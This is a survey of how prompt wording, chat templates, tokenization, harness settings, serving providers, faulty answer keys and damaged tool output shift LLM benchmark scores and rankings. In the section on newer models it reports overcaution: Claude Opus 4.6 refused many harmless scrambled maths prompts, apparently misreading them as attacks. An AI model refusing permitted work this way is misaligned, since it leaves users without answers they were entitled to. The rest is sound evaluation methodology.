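Synonyms on MMLU caused the biggest drop in scores but hardly affected the ranking. The 20 best models each lost between 5.7 and 10.2 points, and only two pairs of models changed places. On AMEGA the losses were small, but the 15 best models started within 5.7 points of one another, so small differences in loss reordered them. GPT-5-Nano lost 1.9 points to the synonyms and fell from fifth to eighth, while Qwen3-30B lost 0.1 and rose from eighth to fifth.

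### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies found a stable ranking on MMLU, the only benchmark they share, but they set different standards for stability. Lunardi and colleagues accepted a τ above 0.9. Kostić and colleagues required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 0.9, so the SQuAD ranking failed with a τ of 0.93 and an interval that reached down to 0.83. Three of their six rankings also miss the looser standard, but by no more than 0.03.

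The rest of the disagreement probably depends largely on how close the models' scores were. The 34 models in the paraphrase study had average scores from 24% to 87%. The lowest six had nearly identical scores on every benchmark, which suggests that they picked the same option number every time. Comparisons between these six and the other 28 make up 168 of the 561 pairs, and hardly any of those could reverse. At the top, four models scored 80% or 81% on MMLU. Reversing their order completely would have lowered τ by only about 0.02. A high τ is therefore good evidence that a strong model will still beat a weak one, but it doesn't tell us much about which of the leading models is best.

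Rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA are also more likely to shift by chance. Kostić and colleagues used 1,000 SQuAD questions, compared with more than 15,000 for MMLU, and AMEGA has only 135 questions and an automatic marker. They do not report how much the ranking would have changed if they had rerun the original questions. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth after the synonym changes. But the ranking seems to be based on similarity of meaning to the accepted answer, and on that measure the models originally ranked eighth to twelfth were within half a point of each other.

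The type of change also matters. Paraphrasing each question separately produces gains and losses that partly cancel out, but a model that handles a new template or option order badly can lose points across the whole benchmark. This fits the larger shifts that Alzahrani and colleagues found, and Brittlebench's finding that added line breaks disturbed the ranking much more than typos did.

Some of the 7.7-point drop may reflect information lost when synonyms replaced technical terms. In one MMLU item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, Llama changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although it had been instructed to keep technical terms. The item tests the name of the theory, which the new wording removed. Lunardi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the answer options unchanged.

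Neither study had people check the rewordings. Lunardi and colleagues give indirect evidence that their paraphrases were sound, but it is weak. They point out that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of paraphrases grew. Adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and faulty paraphrases would raise it too.

### Are larger models steadier?

On MMLU, larger models tended to lose more points than smaller ones when synonyms replaced words in the prompt. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the drop was 0.84. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose fewer points, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. Kostić and colleagues conclude that greater size does not reliably make a model more robust.

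The MMLU correlation is misleading because weak models have few points to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing yields, and lost only 0.9 points. The last column gives a fairer comparison, the share of its lead over guessing that each model lost.

| Model | Original score | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
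| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

By this measure, the largest model in each family did about as well as the smallest or somewhat better. The correction is rough, since it assumes that a model without knowledge would score 25%, but the smallest Gemma model scored 13.3%, presumably because many of its replies were unusable.

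The models in these families also differ in their training. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) controlled for this better by fine-tuning four models on the same 48 datasets, with one template per dataset. They scored how closely the models' answers matched the accepted ones, from 0 to 1, on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. For Llama, the gap between the best and worst template was 0.419 with 1 billion parameters and considerably smaller with 8 billion. The two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, had similar gaps of 0.337 and 0.310. Size therefore helped only in the Llama family, but the larger models were trained with a method that needs fewer computing resources, which complicates the comparison.

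*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger contrast between models. It varies the capitals, separators and option labels in prompts, much as FormatSpread does. Across ten tasks, the average gap between the best and worst layout was 16.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On individual tasks, even the two large models had gaps of up to 8 to 10 points.

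High accuracy can't explain GPT-4.1's steadiness, since its accuracy (62.4%) was barely above Qwen2.5-7B's (60.5%). The scoring method might explain some of it. In another experiment, the researchers compared probability ranking with written answers that had to match the accepted answer exactly. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation across layouts was 1.5 points with ranking and 16 with written answers. In the comparison with GPT-4.1, the small models' standard deviations resemble those for written answers, so some of their instability may come from failing to write the answer in the required form.

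Hua and colleagues found the reverse, with log-likelihood scoring as the unstable method. But their judge, unlike exact matching, accepted any phrasing of the right answer. Seleznyov and colleagues also put two worked examples in every prompt, which showed the models where the answer belonged.

### How a ceiling can imitate robustness

A model can look robust because a test is too easy for it. Suppose changing the prompt template can shrink the right answer's lead over the next most likely option by up to 0.06 in probability. On an easy benchmark of 100 items, the model gets 98 right, and the right answer leads by more than 0.5 in 96 of these, so at most two can become wrong. On a harder benchmark of 100 items, the same model gets 60 right, and the lead is below 0.06 in 15 of them. Its score could fall by up to 15 points, although the template has the same effect on the probabilities in both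 cases.

A high score produces this effect only if the leads are also wide. If all 98 right answers led by only 0.04, they could all flip. In BenchDrift, the strongest models lost the most right answers to rewording, partly because they had the most to lose. To tell whether a model is robust or the test is too easy, a tester can check these leads if the model's probabilities are available, or use a harder benchmark.

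A harder benchmark isn't necessarily more sensitive to the prompt. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU with more reasoning questions and up to ten options instead of four, and tested models on both benchmarks with 24 reasonable prompts. On MMLU, each model's scores usually varied by 4 to 5 points across the prompts, and by 10.98 at most. On MMLU-Pro, they usually varied by about 2 points, and by 3.74 at most.

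If ceiling effects were the main influence, scores should have been more stable on MMLU, where the best models had levelled off at around 87% in 2024, than on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o led with 72.6%. Instead, they were less stable on MMLU. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU questions have only three wrong options, which lets models take shortcuts.

For weaker models, a simpler explanation for the smaller range on MMLU-Pro is that they have fewer right answers to lose. With written reasoning, Llama-3-8B scored 62.7% on MMLU and 35.4% on MMLU-Pro. If a bad prompt made it lose 7% of its right answers on either test, its score would fall by 4.4 points on MMLU but only 2.5 on MMLU-Pro, though it would be equally sensitive on both. This explanation fits GPT-4o less well because its scores were closer together (88.7% and 72.6%). MMLU-Pro changed both the questions and the number of options,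 so the comparison can't identify a single cause, but it does show that the same models can look twice as sensitive on one benchmark as on another.

### Newer models

The best results for recent models come from a severe test. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled competition maths problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in 13 ways and, where decoding was necessary, told the model how to undo the change. One method reverses the characters in each word, which turns the pens question into this:

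> sneP tsoc 2 sorue rof .3 woH hcum od 21 snep ?tsoc

A program can restore the original exactly, so no information is lost. Other methods mix two problems, write the text in a zigzag across a grid, or add pairs of "not" that cancel out.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. The gap between the groups was largest for scrambled characters and grids, which are far from anything people normally type. All the models handled changes to words, such as the double negatives, fairly well. Gemini was weaker on vertical zigzags, scoring 65% on AIME 2024 compared with 99% when the zigzag ran horizontally.

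Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks. Since the prompts were recoverable, a refusal is a failure for the user, but it doesn't show that Claude would have answered incorrectly.

The study can't show whether being newer makes models steadier, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini also differ from the open models in size and training, and GPT-5.4 ran at a very high reasoning setting. The researchers also cut off replies at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, which penalises models that need a lot of text to unscramble the problem. Comparing successive models from one developer is cleaner. GPT-5.5 was steadier than GPT-5.4 when Zhang and colleagues put nonsense before the questions. None of the studies used here tests prompt sensitivity in a model known to date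 from the second half of 2026.

Memorisation also complicates comparisons between model generations, because a newer model may have seen more copies of an old benchmark during training. That would raise its score on the original wording and make any rewording look harmful. Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy for more models on older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not significant. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which pairs advanced maths problems with two kinds of variant. One kind only renames things, while the other changes the setting and the answer but can be solved by the same plan. A model that had only memorised the original answer should fail on the second kind.

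### More reasoning

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models were more robust than others in a test of how reliably models follow system prompts, with clear but uneven gains. Reasoning models also did better in a programming test with renamed variables and misleading comments, but still had serious weaknesses. Both tests compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

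Experiments that vary how a single model reasons give mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning did little to protect Claude in Brittlebench, but it greatly reduced GPT-4.1's instability in the nonsense experiment. Lunardi and colleagues had models produce five separate chains of reasoning for each question and took a majority vote on the answer. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. Many of these models could not reliably reason step by step, so the result may not apply to models trained to do so.

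Written reasoning also adds text to the context, and some of it may distract the model later. Golikov and colleagues tested this by giving models several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and grading only the last answer. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem, while the commercial models lost less accuracy. In the open models the researchers examined internally, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems during work on the last one. This shows that the earlier text still had some influence, but not that it caused the errors.

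### Methods for reducing sensitivity

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) divides the remedies for prompt sensitivity into those that change a model's weights during training and those that testers or users apply afterwards. It notes that ordinary instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact.

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Batch calibration, which corrects a model's general bias toward certain answers, worked best. Suppose the average log-probability over a batch of items under some layout is −0.8 for D and −1.6 for B. On the pens item, the model gives D −0.9 and B −1.1, so its answer is D. Subtracting the averages leaves −0.1 for D and 0.5 for B, which changes the answer to B.

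Batch calibration raised accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap between layouts for six. But it assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the options. When the researchers made one answer correct for 90% of the items, the method did worse because it penalised the model for preferring an answer that was usually right. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

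Fine-tuning on varied layouts was much less effective. It raised accuracy, but it significantly narrowed the gap for only one of the eight models and widened it for another.

Training experiments by Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest one reason. When they put all the templates for an example into the same training step, the templates pushed 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Using one template per step worked better, and raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. Two more elaborate methods, which penalise a model for treating equivalent prompts differently, usually did no better. The penalties worked as intended in training, but their effect largely disappeared on new tasks.

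After every method Sadrieh and Štefánik tried, the difference between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. For Llama-3.1-8B, several methods even lowered the worst score. The researchers partly attribute this to the model's strong starting performance, which left less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why the score fell. They tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters, so training on varied templates may work better at a larger scale.

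Users of commercial models can ask the same question in several layouts and take the most common answer. For GPT-4.1, this majority vote reduced the average gap between the best and worst results from 3.2 to 1.8 points, and for DeepSeek V3 from 4.5 to 2.8, with almost no change in accuracy. But each layout needs its own call to the model, so five layouts cost about five times as much as one.

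## How many faults come from the test itself?

In the studies so far, researchers changed prompts on purpose. Testers also damage prompts by accident, and because a harness builds every prompt the same way, one mistake can affect a whole benchmark. The pens question may be correct in the data file but reach the model broken, and the results will show only a wrong answer. Some of these accidents change scores far more than rewording does, while others change them about as little.

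### A missing chat template and a short reply limit

A conversational model learns to answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the harness leaves out the chat template, the model receives the pens question as ordinary text and may continue it like a worksheet, adding another exercise or a blank to fill in. Using another model family's markers causes a similar problem, because the tokenizer may split each marker into punctuation and letters instead of treating it as a single token.

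Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, measured the damage while checking Cuconasu and colleagues' claim that irrelevant documents in a prompt can improve a model's answers. The original test gave models a question and a passage containing the answer, as raw text without a chat template. Models were instructed to answer in at most five tokens, or with "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and the software stopped every reply after 15 tokens.

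Mazuryk and colleagues changed these conditions one after another. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first with only the passage that contains the answer and then with 14 random passages added.

| Set-up | Llama 2, answer passage only | Llama 2, 14 random passages | Llama 3, answer passage only | Llama 3, 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template, 15 tokens | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
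| Template, 15 tokens | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Template, 100 tokens | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Template, 100 tokens, simpler instruction | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Without the template, 73.6% of Llama 3's replies to the shorter prompt consisted of placeholder text, such as underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". This made adding random passages seem to help greatly. Adding the template raised the model's score by 53 points.

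The same correction lowered Llama 2's score by 52 points. With the template, Llama 2 tended to open with a phrase such as "Here is the answer", and the 15-token limit often cut it off there. A tester who tried only this model might have concluded that the template was the mistake. Raising the limit to 100 tokens recovered most of the lost points.

In the last row, where the instruction no longer mentions five tokens or "NO-RES", random passages slightly lower both scores. The reported benefit of noise therefore seems to come largely from the test's restrictions. However, the last step not only repairs the test but also changes what the prompt asks for. The scoring rule also accepts any reply that contains a correct answer, and a longer reply has more chances to include one, so some of the improvement from the higher limit may come from lenient scoring.

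By comparison, paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of the eight models in Brittlebench by no more than 1.2 points. The template effects here are more than 40 times as large, though the tasks and models differ.

Using a model's native template doesn't always raise scores, even when a short limit isn't the obvious cause. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that native templates lowered accuracy for all six models tested, usually substantially, and therefore leaves them out. The paper also notes that an earlier study's code applied a template to three models but not to Llama-3.2-3B. Any comparison between Llama-3.2-3B and the other three would have mixed two kinds of prompt.

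Choosing between two reasonable templates usually matters less. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compares two sets of markers around the reasoning of OpenThinker-7B, a small open model. Scores on four of six benchmarks differed by at most 1.4 points. The paper calls the results roughly equivalent, but on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model scored 41.8 with one set and 33.6 with the other. Those two scores are hard to call equivalent without repeated runs.

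The template problem also has a less visible form. Many models are designed for text that begins with a special marker. If the chat template includes this marker and the tokenizer adds another, the model receives two, which may have been rare or absent in its training. The effect on benchmark scores is unclear. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found little difference between models trained with and without a start marker, but that comparison doesn't measure the effect of an unexpected second one.

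### A space before the answer

A tokenizer splits the prompt without the text that will follow it, so the end of the prompt always forces a break between tokens. *SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates the problem with a toy language in which the training text contains only the strings AA, AB and BB, in equal numbers, and the tokenizer has a single token for AB. Half of the strings that begin with A continue with B. But the tokenizer always merges AB, so the token A is never followed by the token B in training, and the model predicts another A after the prompt "A".

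*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses the term "prompt boundary problem" for any case where tokenizing the prompt and its continuation together would give different tokens from tokenizing them separately. A trailing space after "Answer:" is a common example.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 open models with the space before the answer letter tokenized either separately or together with the letter. The full text stayed the same, and only the split between prompt and answer changed. Attaching the space to the letter raised every model's MMLU score, by about one point on average and 2.5 points at most. It also changed which model led. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with a separate space, but Qwen won by 83.2% to 82.6% with an attached one. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a passage, attaching the space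 raised Qwen's score by more than 11 points.

According to the paper, the space matters more than changes to the labels or order of the options, which is true of its averages for Llama 3.1 8B, the model it used for the comparison. But placing the options before the question lowered the same model's score by 17 points, so the space is not the most damaging formatting choice. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the gain from the space shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

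The boundary problem therefore mostly affects log-likelihood scoring and models that continue raw text. As *SuperBPE* points out, it doesn't arise in chat models that separate the user's input from the reply with special tokens. It can still be common elsewhere. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) finds that in languages that don't reliably put spaces between words, ordinary prompts often end in the middle of a token, which makes the continuations significantly worse.

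A harness can repair the boundary between prompt and answer. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenizers, deletes the affected tokens at the end of the prompt and makes the model write their content again. If the prompt ended in "Answer: ", it would remove the separate space and allow only continuations that start with a space, such as " B".

### Prompt, sampling settings or server?

Two testers can get different scores from the same model even if neither sends a malformed prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, traces such differences through the whole benchmarking process in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

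GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. Four popular software libraries word its instruction differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with several prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

Those six points are weak evidence of prompt sensitivity because they amount to only about 12 questions. Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same. The temperature also changed along with the prompt, so the experiment couldn't have separated their effects. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now makes little difference to reasoning models on simple benchmarks of this kind.

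Sampling settings can have a larger effect, at least on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on maths benchmarks. Changing only the temperature moved average accuracy by up to 15%. Changing top-p, which sets how many of the less likely tokens the model may choose from, moved it by up to 8%. Even with all settings fixed, the standard deviation between random seeds was 5 to 15 points. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so one answer changes the score by about three points.

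Differences in reply limits also complicate published comparisons. Hochlehnert and colleagues list limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens for the same competition problems, so some models could use less than a tenth as many tokens as others.

For agents, the harness contains much more than a template. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real faults in software projects. Epoch AI reports that changing only the agent software moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. That software includes the instructions, the sampling settings and the tools, so these figures can't be compared directly with the effect of rewording a question.

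The widest differences in scores came from which company ran the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch AI's results, the open model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through Together and Fireworks but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

GLM-4.6's science score can be about half as high on one server as on another, but there is no evidence that the model itself knows less. Epoch AI found that Mancer and AtlasCloud returned empty or cut-off replies, and that Mancer also rejected requests when there were too many. The harness retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Under this rule, a model that would get 80% of questions right scores 40% if half of its replies never arrive. Epoch AI used the rule to expose the problem and normally removes such errors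 before publishing a score, so the gap between servers overstates the error in its usual results.

Some serving faults are harder to notice because every request gets a reply. Amazon Bedrock, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter, didn't receive the correct reasoning setting for gpt-oss, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. A tester who saw only those scores could have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help. Epoch AI also lists outdated chat templates, which can malform a prompt after it has left the tester's computer, among the possible causes of low scores.

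### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

In a long task, the harness also controls how much of its earlier reasoning and messages the model can see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people need. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

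Suppose the model works out on its third move that a lever opens a door. On the next move it can see that it pulled the lever, and any brief note it wrote, but not its reasoning. The record of the move may also be deleted later. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the earlier history. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model, and because it made the changes together, it is unclear how much of the loss came from deleting the earlier history.

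ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then published results for a newer model with and without such features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on non-public games of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The table shows how the gap varied with the model's reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
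|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives all models the same simple interface. It supplies the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. Astra scored 62.7% under these conditions, which ARC Prize can also apply to competing models. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with these memory features, which OpenAI built for it, and that score is closer to what a customer using them would get.

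The lower figure partly reflects a real skill, that of choosing what to write down, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the simpler interface. A tester needs the Standard harness to measure that skill, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether Astra can learn the games.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain between the models came from changing the harness.

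### When the question or its answer is wrong

A test item can be defective even when the harness formats its prompt correctly. Suppose the data file lists option C, 18 euros, as the answer to the pens question. A model that correctly answers 8 euros gets no point under any template. If a typo in the prompt then makes it answer 18 euros, the harness records an improvement. A wrong answer key therefore lowers the score and also reverses how some flips are scored. An omitted condition causes a different fault, because a model may solve one valid reading of the question while the key accepts only another.

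These defects can survive expert review. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original math problems, some at research level, that mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI, which runs it, once estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction, based on second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

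Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the correction a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. The sample estimate had been too low by a factor of about eight, which is a reason to be cautious about similar estimates for benchmarks that haven't been rechecked.

On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and scores one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. If the stored answer was wrong, a model could solve the problem and still score zero. Some errors may have affected only the wording, not the stored answer, so the 42% is not the share of correct replies that the old version rejected.

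Wrong keys lower the scores of strong models the most, because weak models would have missed many of the affected items anyway. In the earlier formula S = a × r, a wrong key has the same effect as a correct reply that the harness fails to recognise. If 10% of the keys are wrong at random, r is 90% for every model, ignoring lucky matches with wrong keys. A model that would score 90% with correct keys then scores 81%, and one that would score 70% scores 63%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, and no model can score above 90%. Somebody who didn't know about the wrong keys might mistake that ceiling for a limit of the models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post from a digital agency, reports higher scores across the board after the correction and broadly the same rankings, as the formula predicts. A few wrong keys could still change which model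 comes first when the leading models are only a few items apart.

### Tools that return damaged output

An agent receives much of its prompt from its tools. If a search tool returns half a record, the next prompt is malformed even though the user and the tester wrote their parts correctly. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this with seven models and 16 simulated tools for jobs such as converting units or checking permissions. A model succeeded only if it chose the right tool, filled in the right details and reported the right result.

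| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions altered | 91.8% |
| User's request altered | 77.3% |
| Tool failures and misleading status reports | 68.8% |
| Returned data altered | 45.5% |

Damaged data lowered success more than altered requests did, although some of the altered requests were vague or contradictory and not just reworded. Success was lowest, averaging 14.2%, when evidence was missing from the returned data.

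A low score is fair only if the agent could have recovered the answer. To check this, Zheng and colleagues had a person examine 60 of the cases with missing evidence. The answer was at least partly recoverable in all of the lightly damaged cases, 70% of the moderately damaged ones and 35% of the heavily damaged ones. In most of the heavily damaged cases, the data no longer supported the answer the benchmark required, and a good agent would have reported the problem instead of answering.

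Zheng and colleagues argue that impossible cases don't explain the failures in general, since people could recover something in 68.3% of the sample, while the best model succeeded in 27.8% of cases. This comparison favours people, because partial recovery counted for them, while the models had to produce the complete answer. The lightly damaged cases are better evidence of a weakness in the models. All the light cases that the person examined were at least partly recoverable, yet for more than half of the light cases, no model produced the complete answer.

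These results seem to conflict with those of Rabanser and colleagues, whose agents mostly handled failing tools and altered data formats well. One likely reason is that *ToolRobustBench* tests a single tool call, so an agent can't call the tool again or look for the information elsewhere. The benchmark also removes and corrupts information, whereas a new format can leave all of it intact.

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon (2026) gave agents that second chance. They added nine kinds of failure to existing benchmarks for customer service and tool use. Six were visible, such as timeouts and malformed responses. The other three returned partial, outdated or false data that looked normal. Each call had only a 60% chance of a clean response, with at most five of these random failures per task. They call this rate intentionally severe, so the losses don't predict what would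 happen with ordinary tools.

Scores fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task group, by as much as 46.7 points. The one rise, on a set of 50 tasks, was within the noise. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls over several turns, GLM-4.7 fell from 77.5% to 38.5%. MiniMax-M2.5 fell less, from 81.5% to 54.5%.

Changing the prompt recovered some of the lost performance without retraining. On a separate set of retail tasks, the failures lowered the success rate of Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, from 64.3% to 20.1%. Chen and colleagues then added information to its prompt about which tools could replace one another, how often tasks had recovered from each kind of error, and when to retry or stop. Success rose to 36.9% under the same failure rate.

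## Which number should a benchmark report?

In the earlier example, a model scored 70%, 72%, 68%, 61% and 74% under five prompt templates. Suppose the 72% came from the benchmark's standard template. A tester could report any of the following.

| Reported number | Example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 72% | Accuracy with the prompt that all testers share |
| Best prompt | 74% | Accuracy after somebody has tuned the prompt to the model |
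| Average | 69% | Accuracy with a plausible prompt picked at random |
| Worst case | 61% | Accuracy with the least suitable prompt |
| Distribution | 61% to 74%, median 70% | How often each level of accuracy occurs |

None of these numbers is wrong. They estimate different quantities, so the choice depends on what the reader wants to do with the score.

### A standard prompt or a tuned one

Reporting the score from a single standard prompt takes the least compute and allows comparisons with results from years ago. It also works reasonably well for broad rankings. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may compare models fairly even though they overstate how well each model would do with other wordings.

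The main objection is that the standard wording may suit some models better than others. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. In one group of word puzzles, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. On most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction differed from the top three by average or best score across paraphrases. The researchers tried each instruction on only 100 examples, so some of these ranking changes are due to chance, and the models date from 2023 or earlier.

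Mizrahi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should test models with many prompts and report a number that fits the intended use. They recommend the best prompt's score for a developer building one product with a fixed template. That score suits a public chatbot less well, because its users type whatever comes to mind. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first at 74% under their best instructions but averaged only 17% and 15% across all instructions.

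The best score is also partly due to luck. If 200 prompts all had the same true accuracy of 80%, and each were tested on its own 100 items, the highest score would be about 90%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the highest-scoring prompt on new examples.

They recommend the average to developers who are presenting a new general-purpose model. For platforms that offer many different tasks, they propose a combined score:

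combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

The model with five templates gets 0.74 × 0.95, or 0.70, while Falcon-7B gets 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32, on the rhyming task. The formula sets a fixed trade-off between best and average scores that not every user would accept. A model that scores 80% with its best prompt and 60% on average gets 0.64, and so does a model that scores 64% with every prompt.

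The plain average has drawbacks too. It can hide disastrous scores on a few prompts among good scores on many others, and it counts every prompt in the set equally, however rarely people would use it.

### The worst wording of each request

People who type a single request can't test ten versions of it first. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, therefore argue for reporting the lower bound. They took open-ended user requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and reviewed and corrected these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's reply with one of its own. The scores are win rates, where 50% means that the model is as good as GPT-4 Turbo. These are the results for four of the seven models:

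| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |

Which model ranks higher depends on the number used. Llama leads on the original wording and in the worst case, while Gemma leads on average and in the best case. ChatGPT beats Mistral only in the worst case.

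"Worst case" can mean two things. Cao and colleagues take the worst result across the 11 wordings of each request, then average those results. Sclar and colleagues look for the one layout that does worst over a whole task. If a model answers half of the items correctly only under template 1 and the other half only under template 2, it scores 50% with either template, but its worst case taken item by item is zero. A report has to state which one it gives.

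Taking the worst result for each item also picks up chance failures, as the BenchDrift figures showed, and for open-ended replies these include chance errors in the judge's scoring. Users also can't rely on the worst case to learn which wordings to avoid, because bad wordings differ between models. Cao and colleagues measured agreement between the seven models' rankings of the wordings on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.24 across all seven and 0.44 within the Llama family. The worst case is most useful where one failure would be serious and the wordings in the test resemble those the system will meet.

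### Ranges and consistency

A report can also give several numbers. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) gives a model's mean, lowest and highest accuracy, along with a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If ten prompts for the pens question produce eight answers of B and two of D, 29 of the 45 pairs agree (28 pairs of Bs and one pair of Ds), so the rate is 64%.

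The researchers varied the prompt, the order of the answer options and the random seed. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 71.1% for Yi-1.5-34B and from 68.8% to 72.4% for Llama-3-70B. Llama's best score is only 1.3 points higher than Yi's, but its lowest is 8.2 points higher.

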